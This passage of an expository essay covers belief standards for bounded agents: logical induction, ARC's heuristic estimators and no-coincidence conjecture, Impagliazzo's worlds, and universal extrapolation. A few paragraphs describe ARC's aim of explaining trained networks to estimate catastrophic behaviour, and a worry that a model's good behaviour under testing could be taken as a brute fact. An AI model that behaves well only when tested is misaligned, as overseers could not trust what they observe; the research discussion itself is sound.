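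None of these standards determines what an agent should believe today about the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. Any finite record of credences, however foolish, could be the beginning of a logical inductor's prices, so a person's beliefs over a lifetime can't violate the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own standard, which requires an agent to learn to treat remote binary digits as even bets but not to do so from the start. They also hold that no theory can determine the odds at which people should bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

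If ought implies can, an efficient agent has no duty to be a logical inductor, because it can't be one. A defender could reply by limiting the opponents' computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction also works with traders limited to linear time, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent may need only a little more time than its competitors. These results suggest a relative standard, under which nobody with less computing time than the agent should be able to profit from its credences forever. This standard seems fair, but it is weaker than requiring that no efficient procedure could do better, and an agent that meets it may still lose to an opponent with as much time as it has.

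Another defense is that an impractical theory can still be a useful guide. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory in full, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complicated ones is common in statistics and machine learning. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian were more skeptical. They suspected, without proof, that simple designs that would choose rightly given enough time may be poor starting points for an agent that has to make the best use of a real machine. Their own standard, bounded optimality, requires an agent to run the best program that its machine can run. It has the advantage of applying to finite machines and finite times. But showing that a program is the best requires showing that no other program does better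 within the same limits, and this often brings back the need for unproven claims about hardness.

Kosoy's theorem about practice questions comes closest to advice that a bounded agent could follow. For hidden bits of discrete logarithms, the agent can generate solved examples, test short programs on them, and adopt the estimates of whichever program did best. If those estimates are 1/2, the agent has a reason for that credence that depends on no conjecture. But it needs the hardness assumption to justify expecting that a longer search would leave the credence unchanged. For a single claim such as Goldbach's conjecture or P ≠ NP, the agent would first need a collection of similar claims with known answers, and the theorem does not specify which claims are similar enough.

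## Why does heuristic mathematical reasoning need a conjecture of its own?

Kosoy's estimator learns from practice questions, but mathematicians also form firm views about single claims without any practice questions to learn from. Number theorists, for example, became confident without a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the reasoning behind such views and ask how a program could carry it out. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety.

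In heuristic mathematical reasoning, an agent assumes that two facts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. The agent can rely on this assumption only if related facts usually have a connection that someone could point out. ARC has turned that requirement into a conjecture.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about $1/\ln 10{,}000$, or 0.109. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" had nothing to do with each other, both would hold with probability $0.109^2$, or about 0.012. There should then be about 1.2 twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. Christiano and colleagues call the general rule the presumption of independence. Without any information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, estimate

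$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Someone may then notice that if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1.6 pairs. The actual number is four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If twin pairs occurred independently, four or more would turn up in about 7% of stretches like this one, so the result is unusual but consistent with the estimate.

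An overlooked connection can make an estimate far more wrong than bad luck can. The same calculation predicts 1.2 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but there are none, because one number in each such pair is even. Applied to all numbers, the presumption gives probability 1 to the false claim that infinitely many such pairs exist. Christiano and colleagues accept this. The probabilities account for luck but not for the risk that a new argument will overturn the whole estimate.

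A subtler case is the equation $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$. If cubes and sums of two cubes were unrelated sets of numbers, the equation would have a solution in positive whole numbers with probability 1, though solutions would be very sparse. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none.

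Failures like this seem to be rare. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a Wikipedia list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument from independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. They had no formal test for whether an argument was convincing, so the figure partly reflects their own judgment.

### What a heuristic estimator has to do

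A proof checker can only accept or reject a proof it is given. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity $X$ and any number of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, and always returns a best guess $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_k)$. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if its input bits satisfy both "$z_1$ and $z_2$" and "$z_2$ and $z_3$". For random bits, each condition holds with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/16. Given the argument that both conditions use $z_2$, the estimator should correct this to 1/8.

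Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. It should return the right value for constants, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should accept proofs as arguments. Its estimates shouldn't change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when arguments are repeated or reordered. It should also presume independence when the arguments give no reason to do otherwise.

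ARC also wants an estimator's errors to be unpredictable. If the arguments it has been given imply that its estimate is probably too low, it should have raised the estimate. This resembles the orthogonality of Kosoy's optimal estimators, whose errors have almost no correlation with anything an efficient algorithm can compute. But Kosoy averages over random questions. A heuristic estimator may be given just one question, so the prediction of its error also has to be an estimate.

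A valid argument can make even a perfect estimator's estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ moves the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore usually mislead the estimator without using a false one.

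ARC is mainly interested in estimators that do not treat sampled inputs as representative of the rest, though sampling is one of the most common kinds of evidence. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a function on $n$-bit strings for which a simple argument suggests an average of 0. The estimator evaluates the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC thinks it should then return $100/2^n$, which for 100-bit inputs is less than $10^{-28}$, because it has no structural reason to expect the other values to match. Treating the 100 inputs as representative would give an estimate of 1.

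$10^{-28}$ is a very poor guide to what to believe. Anyone who has seen a hundred 1s in a row should expect another, and Christiano and colleagues agree that such a sample is more convincing than a heuristic argument. But they want the estimator to explain why the average is what it is, which sampling doesn't do. A heuristic estimator can therefore supply only the part of a standard of belief that concerns what to conclude from arguments. A logical inductor would eventually learn to trust heuristic arguments from their record of success, but it wouldn't give the twin prime argument proper weight on first encountering it.

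### Gowers's principle and a version about circuits

An agent can't use hardness conjectures to decide when to stop worrying about overlooked connections, because they imply that some patterns are impossible to detect, not that every real pattern has a recognizable cause. It can instead use a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of pi in the long run, Gowers would expect there to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. Since there is no sign of any such reason, he thinks the digits are probably evenly distributed.

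The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise statement about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can run backwards, so the circuit never sends two inputs to the same output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

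- if $C$ has property $P$, some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
- $V$ rejects 99% of randomly built reversible circuits, whatever advice of such a length it receives.

To see why the property is striking, take $n = 10$. There are $2^{20}$ inputs of 30 bits that end in ten zeros, about a million. If $C$ shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of hits is therefore 1,024, and the chance of none is about

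$$\left(1 - 2^{-10}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024},$$

or 1 in $10^{445}$. For general $n$ the chance is about $e^{-2^n}$.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, with each gate chosen from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For $n = 10$, that allows about $10^{6400}$ circuits, so many that a great number would still have the property by chance. For $n = 20$, there are about $10^{56{,}000}$ circuits, but the chance for each is about 1 in $10^{455{,}000}$. If large circuits behaved like random shuffles, we should expect none of them to have the property.

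Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and a short description of its gates explains why no input ending in zeros gives an output ending in zeros. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some feature that distinguishes it from ordinary random circuits, and a short string is enough to identify that feature.

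Such an explanation can fall well short of a proof. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$. Whether it produces a hit depends only on the middle $n$ bits of the input, so there are $2^n$ cases, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is 1, and the chance of none is about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier has to accept every circuit of this kind that has no hits. Since there may be no other way to tell these circuits apart, it will probably have to accept the 63% that do have hits as well. The conjecture allows this because hardly any random circuits leave a third of their bits alone.

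### Why 99% and not 100%

If 99% were replaced by 100%, the verifier could never make a mistake, so it would have to accept a circuit with some advice if and only if the circuit had the property. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "no" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Whether $C$ has property $P$ is such a problem, because a single hit proves that the answer is no.

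It is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. Given any circuit $F$ that turns $n$ bits into a single bit, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of bits $(x, y, z)$ that changes nothing if $F(x) = 1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $F(x) = 0$. When $z$ starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly if $F(x) = 1$, so the new circuit has property $P$ if and only if $F$ never outputs 1. (ARC's note on this construction gets this last step backwards.) A verifier that made no mistakes would provide short proofs that a circuit never outputs 1. Every problem in coNP reduces to this one, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a verifier exists.

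Like most complexity theorists, ARC believes that NP and coNP differ. Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the task much easier. The verifier can accept every circuit with the three-block design just described without working out whether $F$ ever outputs 1, because a random circuit almost never has that design.

Under an extra assumption, we can bring the 99% closer to 100%. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks the property but the verifier accepts it with some advice. A hit together with that advice proves that a circuit is a false positive, so recognizing false positives is a problem in NP. We can therefore efficiently translate any circuit $C$ into a circuit $C'$ that lacks the property exactly when $C$ is a false positive. A stricter verifier requires acceptable advice for both $C$ and $C'$. If $C$ has the property, then so does $C'$, and both pass. If $C$ is a false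 positive, $C'$ lacks the property and may well fail. If each round eliminated half the remaining false positives, ten rounds would reduce them from 1% to about 0.001%, though the running time could grow enormously.

This makes the conjecture look slightly less plausible, since it would imply versions increasingly close to something most experts disbelieve. But the extra assumption is doubtful, because the translated circuits have a visibly artificial design, and a verifier that accepts every circuit with that design would eliminate no false positives.

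### A belief in hardness and a belief in easiness

ARC's case for the conjecture combines two different beliefs. One is a conjecture that random reversible circuits of modest depth are pseudorandom shuffles, which resembles the hardness conjectures of cryptography. The other is that striking facts have short explanations, which is a belief that something is easy, at least for someone given the right hint.

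If random circuits didn't behave like random shuffles, the property might not be a coincidence. If more than 1% of random circuits had it, the conjecture would be false, because the verifier would have to accept every circuit with the property. Fairly weak randomness is enough to rule this out. Chebyshev's inequality implies that if random circuits treat every pair of inputs as a random shuffle would, up to a tiny error, the chance of no hits is at most about $2^{-n}$, or 1 in 1,024 for $n = 10$. Ordinary pseudorandomness does not guarantee this bound. With $n = 100$, someone who tried a billion suitable inputs would almost certainly see no hit even if the circuit had $2^{100}$ of them, so no quick test of this kind can tell whether hits exist. If the belief about random circuits turned out to be false, ARC could look for another family of circuits, and Gowers's principle would not be refuted.

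The loss would be greater if striking facts could lack short explanations. Some circuits would then have the property without any recognizable sign of it. An estimator would treat each of them as an ordinary random circuit and put the chance of no hits near zero, and no argument of reasonable length would correct it. Its estimates for randomly drawn circuits would still almost always be right. But agents often care about objects that somebody has selected, such as a neural network that training has adjusted billions of times, and being right on average about random draws doesn't guarantee being right about those objects.

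ARC's confidence in its research agenda depends partly on this conjecture. ARC wants to explain why a trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and then use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. ARC writes that it might stop believing that networks are explainable in this sense, and change direction, if the conjecture were false.

The conjecture would be hard to prove or refute. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to prove that no circuit has the property by chance. A refutation would have to show that NP ≠ coNP, unless it exploited a defect in the choice of random circuits. Showing this would also prove that P ≠ NP, since P = NP would imply NP = coNP. Whether P = NP is still an open question, so nobody has refuted the conjecture in this way.

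Refuting ETH would have little bearing on ARC's conjecture. ARC's random circuits have $n^3$ gates, and the usual translation into 3-SAT needs a variable for every gate, so an algorithm that takes $2^{o(m)}$ steps for $m$ variables may still be slower than trying all $2^{2n}$ inputs.

### Truths without reasons

One objection comes from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. For many simple systems, there seems to be no way to find out what they do except to run them. If a small program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation beyond the steps themselves. Perhaps most mathematical truths are like this, and mathematicians notice the ones that have explanations because they enjoy studying those.

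ARC replies that the principle applies only to coincidences too unlikely to be luck, given how many chances there were for them to occur. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 systems, and something with a 1% chance of happening in each should happen in about ten of them by chance. ARC chose property $P$ so that for large $n$ the expected number of circuits that have it by chance is practically zero, even when every circuit is counted. This reply deals well with the program that stops after 100 steps. It is weaker against circuits that have the property for a very complicated reason, because counting the circuits that have it by chance doesn't show that every reason is short.

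A language for heuristic arguments might have the same gaps that Kurt Gödel found in formal proof. Any fixed formal system leaves some truths unproved and gives others only absurdly long proofs. ARC points out that its verifier only has to distinguish circuits that might have the property from random ones, and doesn't have to treat the advice as a proof. ARC has also looked at small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with the property, and in each case the reason was obvious from the circuit. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because small circuits can be a poor guide to large ones, as the figures for $n = 10$ and $n = 20$ show.

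The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC first considered a version about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier for that version needs no advice because it can try a few random inputs. Restricting the circuits to Toffoli gates would also make the conjecture trivial. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of these gates sends the all-zeros input to itself. No such circuit has property $P$, so a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's present version avoids these problems, but ARC accepts that a clever verifier might make it trivially true too, and would then revise it. ARC considers this more likely than a refutation for an equally uninteresting reason.

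Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises a possible counterexample from ordinary mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of that size, filled with $+1$ and $-1$, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and others at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to thinking that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everybody has missed. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls this an awkward belief to base an AI safety plan on. The complaint is fair, although failing to find an explanation for a few years is weak evidence that none exists.

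A further doubt is whether one language could cover both proofs and probabilities. Some circuits require both at once, although the twin prime argument seems only to use some statistics next to some logic. For example, a circuit might output zero if it finds a counterexample to a certain theorem, and otherwise output 100 scrambled bits. To estimate how often it outputs zero, one needs a proof that there are no counterexamples and a probability of $2^{-100}$ that the scrambled bits are all zero. Such cases make a common language seem a reasonable goal, though not an easy one. Matolcsi, in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, recalls being unable to tell outsiders what kind of object a heuristic argument is.

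### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

The conjecture guarantees that advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* states that there is no simple intuitive reason why finding explanations should be feasible, and calls this the natural candidate for the project's main technical risk.

Cryptography provides an example of this risk. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Suppose somebody used a method like this to disguise the circuit that flips every bit. The disguised circuit would still have a short explanation, namely the original circuit and the random choices made in rewriting it. A verifier could check this explanation by repeating the rewriting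 and comparing the results, but an agent that sees only the disguised circuit might have no efficient way to find it. Hardness conjectures, which excuse an agent for treating hidden bits as coin tosses, would then also excuse it for missing a real pattern.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's answer, which is to watch a neural network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. In the example of the disguised circuit, this would be like watching the circuit being rewritten. *Competing with sampling* proposes that finding the explanation should take at most a constant multiple of the training time.

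The same paper replaces the search for explanations of every coincidence with a more measurable goal. For a given kind of network, there should be an estimator and, for each network, an explanation not much longer than the network. Given the explanation, the estimator should be at least as accurate as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, while taking about as long. For 10,000 inputs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and if the network outputs yes half the time, sampling is typically off by half a percentage point. The estimator must reach this accuracy without assuming that the inputs it has tried are representative of the rest. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires accuracy on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

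ARC reported an algorithm that meets this goal for wide networks with random weights, where no explanation is necessary. This supports the belief that random objects behave as the presumption of independence predicts. The belief that structured objects have usable explanations has much less support. ARC had made partial progress on networks with one trained layer, but it later acknowledged that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

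Matolcsi's greatest worry was that some of what a network does has no mathematical explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of the network will derive those events. If ARC accepts this behavior as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact too. Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of succeeding and reported that people at ARC usually said 10–20%.

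In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC said it now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. Among those, it would prefer the simplest. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes ARC's position easier to test, but ARC must also rely more heavily on the no-coincidence principle, because it can no longer set aside an unexplained pattern in a computation as a brute fact.

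## What should a bounded agent believe if one-way functions do not exist?

Someone who disguises a simple circuit makes random choices and feeds them into an easily computed function, so the input to that function explains the disguised circuit. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient agent can usually find an input that explains the disguised circuit. It then has no excuse for missing the pattern, or for still assigning probability 1/2 to the hidden bits of discrete logarithms.

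The rule counts a credence as good enough if no efficient procedure could do better. It does not mention one-way functions, so it would still apply if there were none. But it would then require much more of an agent, because efficient procedures could do much more.

### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are. Nobody has shown which one we live in. The last column of the table gives the credence that an efficient agent should have, after seeing $y = g^x$, that the hidden exponent $x$ lies in the lower half of its range.

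| World | What is true there | Credence in "lower half" |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful | 0 or 1 |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | 0 or 1, except perhaps for rare primes |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | 0 or 1, except perhaps for rare primes |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | 1/2 if discrete logarithms are hard |
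| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | 1/2 if discrete logarithms are hard |

The first three worlds have no one-way functions. Since $g^x$ is easy to compute, some efficient algorithm in these worlds recovers $x$ in most randomly chosen cases. With Blum and Micali's random shifts, the agent can extend this to every $y = g^x$ modulo the same prime. This method could still fail, but only for rare primes on which the algorithm almost never recovers $x$.

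Discrete logarithms could be easy or hard to compute in both Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line, and one well-known method relies on discrete logarithms. That method would be insecure in Minicrypt, but it might be breakable without computing discrete logarithms, so they could still be hard. In Cryptomania, they could be easy if some other method were secure. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania closest to the real world but called public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because every system then known relied on factoring or discrete logarithms. Lattice problems have since provided other candidates.

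The worlds without one-way functions differ on other questions. Impagliazzo imagined a Professor Grouse who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Grouse can solve and Gauss cannot. Grouse would fail in Algorithmica, because Gauss can find any solution there that Grouse could efficiently check. An agent in Algorithmica could also estimate how likely an event is, given what it has observed, even if exponentially many histories are possible.

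In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. Ignorance is excusable there only about questions that are hard to find. Such questions could still come up if each problem grows out of the solution to the last. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as finding it. If the first takes time $T$ to find, it takes $2T$ to solve. Finding the second then takes $3T$ in total, so solving it takes $6T$, and solving the twentieth takes more than two billion times $T$.

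In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a fast procedure that turned random bits into a hard problem and its solution. Because one-way functions don't exist, Gauss could take the problem, find random bits that produce it, and run the same procedure on them to get a solution. An efficient agent in Pessiland therefore has no excuse for not knowing the answer to a question that an equally limited agent generated along with its answer, and can be excused only for not knowing answers that no such agent can find.

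### Predicting data by inverting its source

The same idea of working backwards applies to forecasting. In 1990, Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proposed that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can predict data from any source that an efficient program could simulate almost as well as someone who knows the source. They called this universal extrapolation but did not publish the details. Hirahara and Nanashima worked them out in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

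Suppose a program uses five random bits as its seed. If the first bit is 0, it prints 1111, and if the first bit is 1, it prints the other four bits. An agent knows the program, has seen it print 111, and wants to predict the last bit. The 16 seeds that begin with 0 fit this output, as do 11110 and 11111. Of these 18 seeds, 17 lead to another 1, so Bayes' theorem gives a credence of 17/18, or about 94%.

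With a 1,000-bit seed, nobody can list the possibilities. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient inverter can find a seed that fits the data, but that seed may not be typical. An inverter that always returned 11110 would lead the agent to expect a 0. The agent needs a seed chosen at random from all those that fit, and Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 how to get one, up to a small error. Their method adds random conditions on the seed, such as "an even number of 1s in these positions", until only about one fitting seed is left. In the example, four conditions are enough, since each halves the number of fitting seeds on average. The inverter must then return the remaining seed, and because the conditions are random, every fitting seed has about the same chance of remaining.

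The agent runs the program on this seed and reads off the next bit. It repeats the whole procedure many times and takes the fraction of 1s as its credence, which comes out close to 17/18. Hirahara and Nanashima explain why a single run is not enough for a good guess. If the next bit is 1 two thirds of the time, a guess from one run is right with probability $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$, while the majority of many runs is right about two thirds of the time.

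Usually the agent does not know the program. In that case, universal extrapolation feeds random bits to a universal computer, which can run any program, and lets it run for $t$ steps. Let $Q^t(x)$ be the probability that the computer prints $x$. If the true source has a description of $d$ bits on this computer, the random bits begin with that description with probability $2^{-d}$. If $t$ is large enough to run the source, $Q^t$ therefore assigns every sequence of data at least $2^{-d}$ times its true probability.

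Suppose an agent receives a penalty of $\log_2(1/c)$ bits when it has credence $c$ in what actually happens. If it predicts with $Q^t$, its expected total penalty is at most $d$ bits higher than that of someone who knows the source, however long the sequence. If $d$ is 100 and there are a million observations, the average excess is at most 0.0001 bits per observation. By a standard inequality, the agent's credences about the next observation are then off by at most about 0.6 percentage points on average. The inverter adds a further error, which the agent can make as small as it likes given enough time.

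### What Hirahara and Nanashima prove

Their theorem assumes no infinitely-often one-way functions exist. An ordinary one-way function has to defeat each efficient algorithm at every sufficiently large input length, while an infinitely-often one has to do so only at infinitely many lengths, which may be far apart. If even this weaker kind does not exist, the extrapolator works at all lengths. If the weaker kind exists but the ordinary kind does not, the guarantee covers infinitely many lengths, for a level of accuracy fixed in advance.

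In the second case, an agent might be obliged to know the answer for 2,000-bit primes but be right to keep a credence of 1/2 for 2,001-bit ones. Impagliazzo mentioned but set aside this possibility, in which people would move back and forth between his worlds as better technology led them to work with longer inputs.

The theorem covers the worst case, but the running time depends on the data. Hirahara and Nanashima measure the difficulty of a string $x$ by its computational depth,

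$$\mathrm{cd}^t(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{Q^t(x)} - K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, with no limit on time. A string is deep if it has a short description that takes too long to use. For every string $x$ of depth at most $\alpha$, the extrapolator's probabilities for the next $k$ bits differ from those of $Q^t$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any event. It is a randomized algorithm, and its running time is polynomial in $t$, $k$, $1/\varepsilon$, the length of $x$ and $2^\alpha$.

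This also gives an average-case guarantee, because efficient programs rarely produce deep strings. The chance that such a program prints a string of depth above $\alpha$ is at most $t \cdot 2^{-\alpha}$, up to a constant factor. If $t$ is a billion, and ignoring the constant, at most about one in a billion of the strings it prints has depth above 60.

A second theorem covers sources that change over time. Alice and Bob share an $s$-bit secret and exchange messages while Eve watches and tries to imitate Bob. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum showed in 2006 that Eve can succeed if one-way functions do not exist and she knows the programs Alice and Bob use. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that she doesn't need to know the programs. She needs about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages to predict the next one to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. The earlier bound was $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$.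 For a 100-bit secret with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the number of messages falls from 100 million to 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Eve's algorithm runs in polynomial time on average over secrets chosen by an efficient program. For an arbitrary secret, it takes time polynomial in 2 to the power of the secret's depth.

Conversely, if infinitely-often one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such sources. Apart from the issue of lengths, the conjecture that one-way functions exist is therefore equivalent to a claim about belief: some sources are simple enough for an efficient program to simulate, yet no efficient agent can learn to predict them. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard, for random strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints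 the string within a polynomial time limit.

Without one-way functions, a bounded agent can therefore come close to what Bayes' theorem requires, at least for data from efficient sources. Finzi and colleagues showed that one-way permutations would force some efficient agents to violate the theorem, but these are a kind of one-way function, so they would not exist either. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica" because weather forecasts there would be extremely precise.

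The obligation has limits. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the running time may contain a huge constant, because it grows exponentially with the depth of the source's own description. They also explain that removing the dependence on the depth of secrets would take fundamentally new proof methods, even in Heuristica. The obligation also covers only efficient sources. A thousand binary digits of pi from position $10^{100}$ onwards have a short description, but known methods need about $10^{100}$ steps to produce the digits from it. Unless someone finds a shortcut, the digits are very deep, and nobody is obliged by the theorem to predict the next one. The usual 10% credence that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit is 7 could be right even in Algorithmica, because P = NP helps only with questions whose answers have short proofs, and nobody knows a short proof for this digit.

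### Programs that work if any program does

An agent also needs to know which algorithm to run. Impagliazzo assumed that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants of the world know it. Without this assumption, there could be a fast algorithm that nobody could use, and "ought implies can" might still excuse agents for not using it. Levin had removed most of this difficulty in 1973 with a method now called universal search.

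Suppose you want an $x$ with $f(x) = y$, and $f$ is easy to compute. Universal search runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of $\ell$ bits about $2^{-\ell}$ of the time, and checks whether each output is a solution. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, if the best program has $\ell$ bits and takes time $T$, the search takes at most about $2^\ell T$. The factor $2^\ell$ does not grow with the length of the input. So if any efficient program solves the problem, universal search also solves it efficiently, and anyone can write down the universal search program today.

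Universal search can compute discrete logarithms because it can check a proposed $x$ by computing $g^x$. It can also serve as the inverter in universal extrapolation because it can run a proposed seed and compare the output with the data. So even without knowing a fast inversion algorithm, we can write an explicit program that predicts every efficient source nearly as well as possible if one-way functions do not exist.

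The constant factor makes universal search useless in practice. If a 300-bit program could find a certain logarithm in a millisecond, universal search might need $2^{300}$ milliseconds, or about $2 \times 10^{87}$ seconds. Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, lists as an open problem whether some optimal search could always come within a fixed factor, such as 10, of any competitor on large enough inputs. If "efficient" is meant asymptotically, an agent in Pessiland that knew no practical method would still have no excuse, because it could have run universal search. This is a good reason not to apply an asymptotic standard directly to an agent working with a 600-digit prime.

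Levin also constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. It takes a program $M$ and a string $x$, and outputs $M$ and whatever $M$ prints on $x$ within a quadratic time limit. This limit is enough because any slower one-way function can be modified to meet it by adding input bits that the program copies to the output. With enough extra bits, the original running time is at most quadratic in the input's length.

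If some program of $\ell$ bits computes a one-way function, about one in $2^\ell$ random inputs to Levin's function begins with that program, and an efficient algorithm fails to invert nearly all of those. Applying Levin's function to many independent inputs at once makes it hard to invert in almost all cases, because an inverter has to succeed on every input. For a 300-bit program, this takes more than $10^{90}$ inputs. *New Combinatorial Complete One-Way Functions* (2008) calls Levin's construction "useless" for this kind of reason.

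Levin later found a version that doesn't use programs. Its input is a top row of square tiles, each with a letter at every corner, and a list of permitted tiles. Neighboring tiles must have matching letters. The function keeps adding a tile wherever exactly one permitted tile fits, until the tiles fill a square, and then outputs the bottom row and the list. Levin proved that this function is one-way if and only if one-way functions exist.

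Universal one-way functions let an agent assume less. To keep a credence of 1/2 that a discrete logarithm lies in the lower half of its range, the agent has to assume that discrete logarithms in particular are hard to compute. If it instead uses the strengthened universal function and asks Goldreich and Levin's question, whether a randomly chosen set of the input's binary digits adds up to an odd number, 1/2 is a good credence as long as any one-way function exists.

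### Excuses for agents with a fixed time limit

Even in Pessiland, an agent with $n^3$ steps might be right to keep a credence of 1/2 on questions that take $n^{10}$ steps to answer. Cryptographers have looked for functions with this kind of gap, hoping they would provide some security even if one-way functions do not exist. Alman, Huang and Yeo (2025), in *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography*, show that several of the main candidates would fail in that case too.

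One of them is $k$-SUM. The agent sees $k$ lists of $n$ random numbers modulo some $m$ and has to find one number from each list so that they add up to 0. According to the average-case conjecture, this takes about $n^{\lceil k/2\rceil}$ steps, so a larger $k$ would make the problem harder. (The case $k=3$ has already failed, because the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis applies to random lists too.)

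*Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* (Nogler, Sheffield and Xi, 2026), a student project at MIT, gives a short version of the proof. To plant a solution in three lists modulo 101, you could pick 17 from the first list and 30 from the second, and put 54 somewhere in the third, so that the three numbers sum to 0. Planting takes roughly linear time for every $k$, and for a suitable $m$ the lists look enough like random lists that happen to have a solution. Anyone who can invert the planting procedure can therefore solve $k$-SUM.

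Levin's universal function contains all programs that run in roughly linear time. If one-way functions do not exist, some algorithm inverts it in $n^c$ steps for a fixed $c$, and the same $c$ works for the planting procedure at every $k$. Once $k$ is more than about $2c$, this inversion is faster than the conjecture allows. Nogler and colleagues extend the argument to other problems in which a few items among many have a certain relation. In Pessiland, an agent with $n^c$ steps could not use limited computation as an excuse on any of these problems, however large $k$ is.

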